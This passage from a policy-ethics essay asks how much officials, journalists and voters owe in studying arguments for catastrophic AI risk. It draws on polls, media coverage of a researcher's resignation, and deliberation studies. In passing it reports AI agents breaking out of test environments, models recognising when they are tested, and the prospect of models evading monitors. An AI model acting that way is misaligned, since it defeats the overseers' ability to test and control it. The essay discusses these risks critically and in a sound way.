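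The first of these describes a solution to alignment, which the institute had apparently just told Burnham nobody can yet prove. He therefore owes an account of what should happen if developers can't meet it. One answer had already been proposed in Parliament. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked him in September to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel banning superintelligence, and that the government called this the wrong approach. It may well be, but a prime minister who then warns of a "dangerous tipping point" has to say why his guardrails are a better response than a ban. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, criticised the government in October for failing to agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

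On the public record, the British government inquired better and gave fuller reasons than the American one. That doesn't make a slowdown the right policy. An American official could have met all these tests by gathering the same evidence, considering a negotiated slowdown, and rejecting it after judging that China would cheat.

### Using experts without handing over the decision

Few ministers could assess a paper on instrumental convergence, and nobody should choose ministers for that skill. Governments have hired people who can. Britain created an institute for this purpose after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It employs over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The United States set up a similar body, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

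A minister who relies on the British institute meets most of the conditions for deference. Its staff do the work themselves, and in May they published tests showing that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. When one of their own agents misbehaved, they stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. The minister should still allow for the institute's interests. It is part of the government, and its findings may make government policies look bad. It also needs the companies' cooperation to study their models closely.

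Officials in countries without such an institute can turn to the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. Officials can use it to see where experts disagree, including about loss of control. Since it predates the summer's incidents, anyone relying on it in December also needs something newer, such as the UN panel's brief.

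The official must still ask the question. The education secretary in the Tameside case had a large and expert department, but nobody told him whether the head teachers would cooperate, apparently because he never asked. A minister who asks only whether a model has passed its tests may never learn that it can recognise when someone is testing it.

Officials, like chief executives, have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. An institute may find that it can't rule out that a new model would evade its monitors. Whether the public should bear that risk for the sake of cheaper medicines or a lead over China is a political decision, and voters can't hold a laboratory to account for it. To make that decision, the minister has to know which premise of the argument for catastrophic risk the finding supports, what the best critic would say about it, and what new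 result would reverse the decision.

### Regulator, minister and ordinary legislator

A specialist regulator needs the most knowledge, because other officials will defer to it. The clearest example is an official who enforces the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. An official who can take a product away from 450 million people, or leave a dangerous one on sale, should study the arguments for several weeks, as a safety researcher would, and keep up with them. EU law also obliges the Commission to state reasons for its decisions, and companies can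 challenge those decisions in court, so the legal duty comes close to the moral one. But the legal duty is lopsided, because a company that loses its market will sue, while people put at risk by a decision not to act will find it much harder to do so.

About twenty hours of study in the first year seems a fair minimum for a minister responsible for AI, the same as for a company director. The minister should spend some of that time questioning an able defender of the argument and an able critic, preferably together, and should read at least one incident report in full. The minister has to reach the grade of answer, because a minister who approves or blocks a policy is responding to the argument, whether or not they have understood it. A health minister whose hospitals want to use AI agents needs less study and can rely on colleagues for the rest.

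An ordinary legislator votes on fisheries, pensions and hundreds of other matters, and can't study each one for twenty hours. Two or three hours is enough to learn the four premises and the standard replies. After that, the legislator can usually follow colleagues on the relevant committee, if some of them have done the work. Legislators have a greater duty to study the arguments when they propose a bill, sit on that committee or have a deciding vote. The committee that heard Burnham in November consists mainly of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. It can ask a prime minister questions that voters can't, but this protects the public only if some members know which questions to ask.

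### What legislators seem to know

There is little public evidence about what legislators know. About one in twenty members of the two houses backed the letter supporting Sobel's bill. This shows that concern about superintelligence has spread beyond a few enthusiasts, but a signature is no better a test of understanding for an MP than for an employee of an AI company. In the United States, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* mentions that Vice President JD Vance, who presides over the Senate, read *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI development could go badly. He has met the argument in a fairly demanding form, though this doesn't show what he made of it.

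What legislators say in public is also a weak guide to whether they have studied the arguments, because elections also shape what they say. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, each with between 1,005 and 2,140 respondents. Across the polls, 55 to 77 percent said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The wordings differed, and the highest figure came from a question that mentioned waiting until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. A member of Congress who reads these polls has a reason to sound worried even without reading any of the research, though a large data centre in the district may be a reason to sound calm.

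Researchers could easily find out more by putting questions like Field's to a random sample of legislators, in person, so that their staff couldn't answer for them. Field asked people to rate their own knowledge, which politicians may exaggerate, so it would be better to ask legislators to explain why a machine without a survival instinct might resist being switched off. Parliaments could also publish who briefed their members on AI, for how long, and whether any critic took part. Burnham set a useful precedent by publishing the institute's letter, which shows what he had been told by the time he spoke.

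### Present harms and official attention

The objection that speculative catastrophes take time away from present harms applies more strongly to officials than to researchers. A parliament can pass only so many bills in a session, and a minister who spends the autumn on superintelligence may never get to automated welfare decisions. Companies may even prefer that officials focus on future systems, since rules about those cost them less than rules about the systems they already sell.

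But a government has many officials, and it can require them to consider both present harms and catastrophic risks. In his October speech, Narayan warned about increasingly powerful systems and listed what he had done about present harms, including a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Some measures address both. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Such reports would help a hospital whose software has failed and give early warning of AI agents that evade control.

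A duty to consider both catastrophic risk and present harms doesn't require equal time or money for each. A minister might study the case for catastrophic risk, find it weak and spend nearly the whole budget on fraud and discrimination. Another might do the reverse. Either could satisfy Lord Diplock's test, as long as they had looked into the problem they ranked second. Whether stories about catastrophe distract the public from present harms is a separate question, which researchers have tested with experiments. A minister shouldn't assume that they do as an excuse not to read the arguments.

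## What journalists owe

Most voters will never read Carlsmith's argument or Thorstad's criticisms of it. They learn about catastrophic AI risk from the news and rely on reporters to understand what they report. News organisations invite that reliance because their business depends on it, and few readers can ask a researcher what a number meant. Reporters who cover the subject therefore have a duty to study it, for much the same reasons that pharmacists have a duty to study drug interactions.

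Journalists owe readers an accurate account of who claims what, on what grounds, and who disagrees, but not a verdict on whether AI will kill everyone. Reporters who cover courts don't need to be able to try a case, but they will mislead readers if they confuse being charged with being convicted. Reporters who cover AI will likewise mislead readers if they can't tell a reason for fearing it from a vivid expression of that fear.

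### Four jobs in a newsroom

A general reporter, who may get the story at noon and have to file by three, needs to be able to state the four premises and know who could explain or criticise them. A technology reporter returns to the subject every week, and colleagues defer to them. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026), Forlini, an AI reporter, recalls a friend on the arts and culture beat asking for her thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it. A reporter who gets that question should know the standard replies and, after some months in the job, have assessed the argument.

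Columnists tell readers what to conclude, so they should assess the arguments for catastrophic AI risk before writing about them. They can avoid this duty by choosing another topic.

Editors decide who covers a story and what to cut, and they usually write or approve the headline, which is all that many people read. In September 2026, HotHardware ran the headline *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, which confused one person who had quit with another who had given a ten-year estimate and kept his job. The article itself kept them apart. Maxwell (2026) reported the same estimate under the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, which left out the words "more than". An editor who had read the original posts could have quickly fixed either headline.

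### Balance when the experts disagree

Journalists have long tried to be fair by giving both sides of a dispute. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken's *How to Balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (2020) describes how balanced reporting, which presents opposing hypotheses without favouring any of them, can conflict with the norm of reliable reporting, which favours the hypothesis most likely to be right. A reporter can't follow both norms when the evidence is lopsided.

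Climate coverage is the standard example of false balance. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined a random sample of 636 of the 3,543 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural. Another 35 percent presented both but stressed the human contribution, 6 percent presented only the human contribution, and 6 percent stressed doubts about it. Anyone who relied on these newspapers could easily have thought that climate scientists were evenly split. The early coverage is easier to defend, because the UN's climate panel didn't report a discernible human influence until 1995.

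Gerken proposes that journalists present each hypothesis in a way that reflects the nature and strength of its scientific justification. On climate, that means giving sceptics little space and explaining why. This approach is harder to apply to AI because Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger, and surveys find wide disagreement among researchers. A reporter who treated either side as fringe would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, which is the opposite of the mistake reporters made on climate.

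Gerken's proposal is more useful when applied to each claim separately. The companies concerned have confirmed that AI agents have broken out of test environments, so a reporter needn't find someone to deny it. Whether future systems would have goals that lead them to disempower humanity is disputed, so an article that depends on that claim needs an informed critic. Pairing an enthusiast with a pessimist isn't a substitute, because both can agree that AI will soon be enormously powerful, and the audience will never hear from anyone who doubts it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* also criticizes coverage for offering a choice between AI saving us all and AI killing us all, while neglecting the many possibilities in between.

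Under the code of ethics that the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, adopted in 2014, journalists should verify information, use original sources whenever possible and provide context. They should take special care not to oversimplify when they promote or summarise a story, and "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy". They should identify sources clearly, so that the public can judge the sources' reliability and motives. The code is voluntary, doesn't require equal space for both sides and doesn't mention AI risk, but a reporter who printed a probability of extinction without asking what it was based on would hardly be following it.

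### A resignation and a number

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked for three years on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI's own developers seriously think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade.

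According to Gaydio, a British radio station, Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low but worried about AI using its abilities to build a smarter version of itself, which was "happening faster than we thought". He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. These reasons bear on the capability and misalignment premises. The BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), added that he hadn't spelled out how AI could wipe out humanity. This is good reporting, because readers learn from it which part of the argument is missing.

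A figure such as 10 percent conveys little without the reasoning behind it. Suppose one researcher gives the capability premise an 80 percent chance of coming true within ten years and each of the other three a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. Another gives capability only 20 percent, but each of the others 80 percent. Both arrive at about 10 percent:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

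0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10

If AI progress stalled, the second researcher would see little remaining risk for the decade. If AI reached full capability, the second would be far more alarmed than the first, with an estimate of about 51 percent compared with 12.5 percent. A reporter can find out which kind of researcher they are quoting by asking which step the researcher doubts most.

The comparison below covers seven accounts that reached very different audiences. Fortune published *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), and the Associated Press published *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The others are The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning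 as the Pentagon rejects it*, Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Zeteo's list of nine worried insiders, and an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in his newsletter, Interconnects.

| Account | Reasons for the fear | Informed critic on the argument | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | Weak alignment methods, recent hacks, a survey | None | Share offerings, as one pressure among several |
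| Huamani | Recent break-outs; leaves out the 10 percent | None | Share offerings and competition, briefly |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Recent break-outs, but not Hubinger's reasons | None | Hardly discussed |
| The Next Web | Rapid acceleration, in a line or two | Gary Marcus, in one sentence | Coxon's shares; the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| Gizmodo | One line on competition between companies | None | Coxon's shares, in the opening paragraph; the rest is mostly about his sudden fame |
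| Zeteo | Almost none | None | Most of the comments |
| Interconnects | The case for self-improving AI, step by step | Lambert himself | Discussed, with a defence of Coxon's sincerity |

Among the news reports, Nolan's explains the fear best. She quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who said that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that models from several companies had recently hacked their way out of tests. But she is wrong to call Hubinger's figure close to the 10 percent that a typical researcher gave in a 2022 survey. The survey figure was for extinction or severe disempowerment from losing control of advanced AI at any time. Hubinger's figure was for the much stronger claim that everyone will die within ten years.

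Several outlets explained better what such numbers mean. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* said that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a measurement, and that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero, though it named none of them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described the main routes to catastrophe and quoted Hinton's remark that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". It also quoted LeCun, but only on how likely he thinks doom is, so readers learned that he disagreed but not why.

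### What a critic could have added

Lambert's essay shows what the news reports lacked. Defenders of the fast scenario argue that AI already helps build AI and is superhuman in some fields, so it will take over more of the work until it surpasses people at everything relevant. Lambert answers that they underrate the human bottlenecks in building models and deciding how companies use their resources. He also expects AI's abilities to remain uneven, with large gaps in intuition and creativity, so he expects much smaller returns from self-improvement than insiders do. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously and accuses the companies of not watching their models closely enough.

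One of Lambert's readers replied that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a substantial risk of losing control, without any self-improvement. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks control problems can only come later, but it doesn't show that such problems could kill everyone, which Lambert denies. A reporter would have learned more about Hubinger's estimate by putting both points to him than by asking ten colleagues whether they shared it.

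Journalists should question critics as well. Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. A defender of the warnings might reply that a chess novice can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which move will win. Marcus could then ask why anyone should compare AI to a grandmaster when machines depend so much on people for electricity and repairs. An exchange like this would give readers an argument to follow. The Next Web also quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who called the warnings a "doom loop" and said that the free market and cooperation with government could reduce the harms. It usefully disclosed that the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic. But quoting a senior official's dismissal is no substitute for having a critic explain what is wrong with the warnings.

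### Motives in place of reasons

Readers have a right to know what a source stands to gain. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value. He still had shares in OpenAI. The Daily Wire suspected from his short tenure that he had joined with the idea of quitting, and complained that other outlets hadn't mentioned how short it was. That complaint is reasonable, but the four months can make him look either selfless or opportunistic, and neither impression helps anyone decide whether AI could escape human control.

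In a more important but less noticed part of the Axios interview, Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to cut corners would make it do so in future. This qualifies his public statement that neither company was acting responsibly, and every later report of that statement could have included the qualification.

Forlini's more substantial criticism was that Coxon offered no proof. She wanted screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders disregarding warning signs. Coxon had accused a company of negligence and claimed that future systems might kill everyone, all in one thread, and a reporter has to separate the two claims. Forlini was right to ask for documents to support the accusation of negligence. But no screenshot can show what a system nobody has built would do, so a reporter should ask for the reasons behind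 the claim about future systems.

The attention Coxon received isn't evidence for either claim. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) compares Coxon's post, which had over 100 million views within days, with a very similar 2024 resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike, which had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had prepared the audience, and cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. An outlet that reports that a post has gone viral becomes part of the cascade, so it should give readers the reasons as well as the view count.

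Lambert says Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. This is normal practice and doesn't make his warning insincere. But an exclusive gives a newspaper a head start on its rivals, and the paper can use some of that time to find a critic.

### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The June 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of extinction helps technology companies. The image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and makes countries race to develop AI, which weakens the case for regulating it. It also lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while people affected by biased decisions, surveillance or lost jobs are heard less.

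Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested whether headlines about catastrophic AI risk distract people from present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

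With so many participants, the experiments probably would have detected even a modest distraction effect, so an editor has little reason to fear that one story about extinction will make readers stop caring about discrimination. But participants read a few headlines once, so the experiments can't show what months of coverage would do. They also measured what people said about their worries, not what they later read, voted for or campaigned about. And they didn't test most of Nature's argument, which concerns who gets to speak and what governments do.

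Fear of extinction doesn't seem to have distracted people from AI's present harms in 2026. According to Lichtenberg, by the time Coxon posted, a Reuters/Ipsos survey had found that 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates from data centres, and two governors had moved to pause or restrict construction. The fear spread among people who were already angry about present harms. But Lichtenberg's polls predate the post, so they can't show whether that anger faded afterwards.

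Distraction is a more serious worry inside newsrooms. Shakeel Hashim, an AI journalist, has estimated that about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time. If five of them spend a week on one resignation, a quarter of that week's full-time coverage goes to a single story, and nobody may be checking the software that decides who gets welfare payments. An editor can limit the distraction by assigning one reporter to explain the argument properly instead of five to collect reactions to it.

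### Who pays for AI reporting

Outside money funds some of these reporting jobs. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds articles and places reporters in newsrooms, and its donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which both take catastrophic AI risk seriously. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls the centre a funding pipeline that shapes how influential newsrooms cover AI. It calculates an average of more than $7,600 for each article from the centre's public accounts, with some grants as high as $20,000.

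The sums alone don't show bias, because an investigation can take months and few newsrooms can afford one. The centre also says that its donors have no say in editorial decisions. A donor can still influence coverage by funding reporters who were already interested in one kind of risk. The best evidence would come from comparing funded and unfunded articles in the same outlet to see which risks they cover and how often they quote informed critics, but the Dossier's figures don't measure either.

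AI companies also pay some news outlets. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. In both cases, under the Society of Professional Journalists' code, journalists should disclose conflicts of interest they can't avoid and deny donors and advertisers favoured treatment. An outlet should put the disclosure in the article itself, because few readers will look for a list of donors on another page.

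### Checks for an hour, a day and a month

In an hour, a general reporter can:

- Read the original post or paper, and write down who made the claim, what outcome it covers and by when. This would also have caught a small error in Nolan's report, which dated Coxon's post to Monday instead of Tuesday.
- Ask the source which premise they find weakest and why they believe the others. If they don't answer, say in the article that they gave no reasons.
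- Ring someone who knows the argument and rejects it, and ask what is wrong with the argument before asking about the person who made it.
- Read the headline against the notes, checking names, numbers and words such as "more than" and "personally".

A reporter who has a day can put the critic's best point to the source and the source's reply to the critic. They can also read one incident report in full and find out what each person quoted stands to gain. If anyone alleges misconduct, they can ask for documents and the company's response. A columnist who hasn't covered the subject before needs at least a day.

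In a month of part-time reading, a technology reporter can study Carlsmith and Thorstad, assess each premise and find specialists to call about each one. The reporter should also review the outlet's last twenty articles on catastrophic risk and count how many gave a reason for the fear and how many quoted an informed critic. If either count is as low as three, the editor needs to see it before assigning another article on the subject.

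## What ordinary citizens owe

A voter who reads about AI in the news owes much less study than the reporter who wrote the story. Nobody relies on the voter to explain instrumental convergence, and she can't delay a model's release or summon a minister. One can even make a respectable case that she owes none.

### Why one voter's study seldom pays

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters rarely gain by informing themselves, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin later estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If a voter would gain $10,000 from the better candidate winning, that chance is worth a sixtieth of a cent to her.

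That calculation counts only the voter's own gain. Suppose she also cares about other people, and the better choice on AI would be worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans. Her chance of deciding the election is then worth about $5,700. Using the chances from the earlier value-of-information calculation, studying AI before she votes is worth about $57, enough to justify an hour or two of reading. The $1,000 is invented, and the real figure would be close to zero if the candidates had the same AI policy.

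The philosopher Michael Huemer raised a different problem in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). A layperson can adopt the experts' view, hold no view, or collect the arguments and judge them for herself, and Huemer argued that the last is usually the least reliable. If she reaches the experts' view, she could have got there by asking them, and if she reaches a different one, she is probably wrong. For example, if an expert is right 80 percent of the time and a novice 60 percent, and they reason independently about a yes-or-no question, the expert will be right in about 73 percent of their disagreements.

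Huemer recommended suspending judgement when experts disagree. On AI, that would mean having no opinion about how likely a catastrophe is. This seems sensible for most people, but they can follow the advice only if they know that the experts disagree.

### Why citizens still owe something

Governments decide what AI companies may do, and they act in their citizens' name. Iris Marion Young's idea that many people can share responsibility for an injustice extends naturally to a danger that voters let their government ignore. Simmons would object that most people never chose to be citizens, so citizenship can't impose duties on them. But the general duty to avoid careless harm doesn't depend on consent, and anyone who votes or campaigns helps decide what risks other people bear. Each citizen's share of the responsibility is tiny, which is a reason to ask for an hour of study rather than a month.

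Officials also respond to public demands, so it matters what those demands are. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats attacked the Trump administration for resisting AI regulation before the November midterm elections. "Keep AI under human control" is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between outside audits, a pause and a treaty.

In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argued that citizens may abstain, but that those who vote must have good grounds for thinking their choice serves the common good. He compared badly informed voters who help choose a harmful government to someone who joins a hundred-person firing squad about to shoot an innocent child. One more bullet will make no difference, but it is still wrong to join when it is so easy to decline.

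Brennan's rule fits a referendum on AI better than a general election, where voters can't abstain on one issue and vote on the rest. A woman who has never thought about AI can surely choose a candidate for his hospital policy, but she would break the rule if AI decided her vote and all she knew about it came from a headline. Critics worry that the people who abstain would mostly be poorer and less educated, so governments would neglect them. That is a good reason to keep the standard for voters low enough that hardly anyone has to abstain.

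### What a novice's own reading is good for

Even if Huemer is right that novices rarely find the truth by themselves, their reading may have other uses. Winokur (2025), in *Inquiring for yourself for others*, discusses Matheson's puzzle about why anyone should think a question through when an expert could just tell them the answer. Matheson replies that a novice can gain things other than knowledge. She may come to understand why a claim is true, handle later objections better, or follow a debate without knowing who is right. She may also answer questions she hadn't asked, find a new approach to another problem, or become humbler.

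Following the debate and coping with later objections are the most useful of these to a citizen. Someone who knows that much of the dispute is about what goals AI systems would have can tell that a faster chip doesn't settle it. She is also less likely to be swayed by a frightening or reassuring post.

Winokur distinguishes shallow research, or sorting through what experts say, from deep research, or weighing the evidence oneself. Shallow research is enough to learn who disagrees and why. Deep research on AI risk takes weeks and can mislead. Winokur draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that people tend to stop inquiring when a subject suddenly feels clear, which a manipulator can exploit by offering a bad theory that feels very clear. Both "it's just a machine, so unplug it" and "anything smarter than us will kill us" can produce that feeling in someone who has read very little.

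### What the public believes

The five national American polls that Hendrix collected all show widespread concern:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% slow down or stop |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
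| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% slow down or stop |

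The 22-point gap between CBS and Quinnipiac, whose polls were about a week apart, is too large to be chance, since the margins of error are between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points. The wording probably explains much of it. Quinnipiac offered a stop that would last only until someone had evaluated the systems, and 30 percent chose it, while only 12 percent of CBS's respondents wanted companies to stop. An informed person might well support a temporary stop and oppose an indefinite one. The Economist's question didn't list "the right pace" as an option, though respondents could give that answer, and this may have raised its figure. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll that fell just below the range, with half of voters saying that AI was moving too fast.

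In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing so. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

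None of these questions tested whether people knew an argument. The pollster records the same answer whether a person says AI is moving too fast because she fears for her job, because her electricity bill has gone up, or because she has assessed all four premises. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. On the larger danger, he mentioned the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control it. His remarks show only awareness, the first grade of engagement, though he may know more than he told the reporter.

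The party figures suggest that many people take their view from politicians they trust. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said so in an AP-NORC poll, and the gap in the CBS poll was wider, at 68 to 41 percent. Democrats and Republicans might also differ because they disagree about regulation in general. The polls can't show whether either group has looked into the question.

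An older survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,202 adults directly how much they had read or heard about concerns over AI. Twenty-eight percent said a lot, and 35 percent said a little or nothing. The concerns ranged from biased software to uncontrollable systems, so the share who had heard a lot about catastrophe was probably smaller. The respondents then read arguments for and against making companies test AI before using it for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. In the first pair, 83 percent found the argument for testing convincing and 60 percent the argument against, so at least 43 percent found both convincing. Some of them may have seen real merit on each side, but working out which argument is stronger takes more than a quick reading. In the end, 79 percent favoured the tests.

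People are entitled to want caution about AI without studying it first. A government should take these figures seriously as evidence of what risks the public will accept, but they are poor evidence of how large the risks are.

### When people hear the arguments

Hardly anyone has measured how the public's views on catastrophic AI risk change after hearing the case for it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

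The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

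Kestin and Soares take the extra confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally be Nguyen's feeling of clarity, since an hour with one persuasive speaker is a short time to become surer about a question that divides experts. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The results show that a short event can change newcomers' views, but not whether the change brought them closer to the truth.

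Deliberative polls are better designed for this purpose. The organisers recruit a representative sample and give it balanced briefing papers, then let small groups discuss the subject and question competing experts. They measure opinions before and after, often alongside a control group that doesn't deliberate. Stanford researchers have run several on AI, but about nearer matters:

- Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum with Meta at which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave.
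- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about decision-making algorithms, with 202 participants from across the United States and 273 in a control group.
- At a forum in November 2025, described in Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*, 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. They preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to riskier ones with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent takes it.

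Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that in another of these forums, participants in several countries saw considerably more benefit in AI after deliberating. People who discussed the drawbacks and benefits of AI became more positive, while people who heard a talk about extinction became more worried. Both groups learned something, but what they learned depended on what the organisers presented. A citizen who wants to avoid this should hear at least one able person from each side.

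A citizens' assembly goes further than a poll by making recommendations. EPFL, a Swiss university, reports that 40 people produced 20 proposals on AI after four days of deliberation. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. They argue that companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but that each needs a witness they all trust to confirm that the others are slowing down.

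If such an assembly met, other citizens could reasonably rely on it for some questions, because its members would have studied the arguments and would own no shares in AI companies. But *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which is different from diagnosing a technical problem. The nurse could defer to an assembly about whether a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe is acceptable, but she would still need specialists to estimate that chance.

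### A minimum for everyone

A citizen with no special influence over AI owes three things:

1. She should know that informed people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. She should know roughly why they disagree.
3. She should not spread confident claims that she hasn't checked.

Ordinary citizens need to understand the arguments only well enough to tell a neighbour that some experts expect very capable AI systems to have goals nobody intended and to resist correction, and that others doubt at least one of these claims. Learning this takes an hour at most.

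People could also give an hour each to other serious questions. Fifty of them would take 50 hours, which could be spread over several years, while a hundred hours on each would take two and a half years of full-time work. Even the duty to spend an hour is weak, and a sick child or an exhausting job can override it. The third requirement has far fewer exceptions, because saying nothing takes no time. It covers reposting as well as speaking, but someone who shares an article and asks whether it is right hasn't claimed anything.

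Some activities raise the minimum because they increase a person's influence or lead others to rely on what the person says. A candidate for office should spend the same two or three hours as a legislator before promising voters anything about AI. Someone who gives $50,000 to a group that campaigns for or against a slowdown should spend at least a day on the arguments, or let an adviser who has studied them choose the group. Teachers who cover the subject need to know the standard replies, since their pupils have to be there and can't easily check what they hear. A person who tells a large audience what to conclude is doing a columnist's job and should assess the arguments first.

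### A nurse and a podcaster

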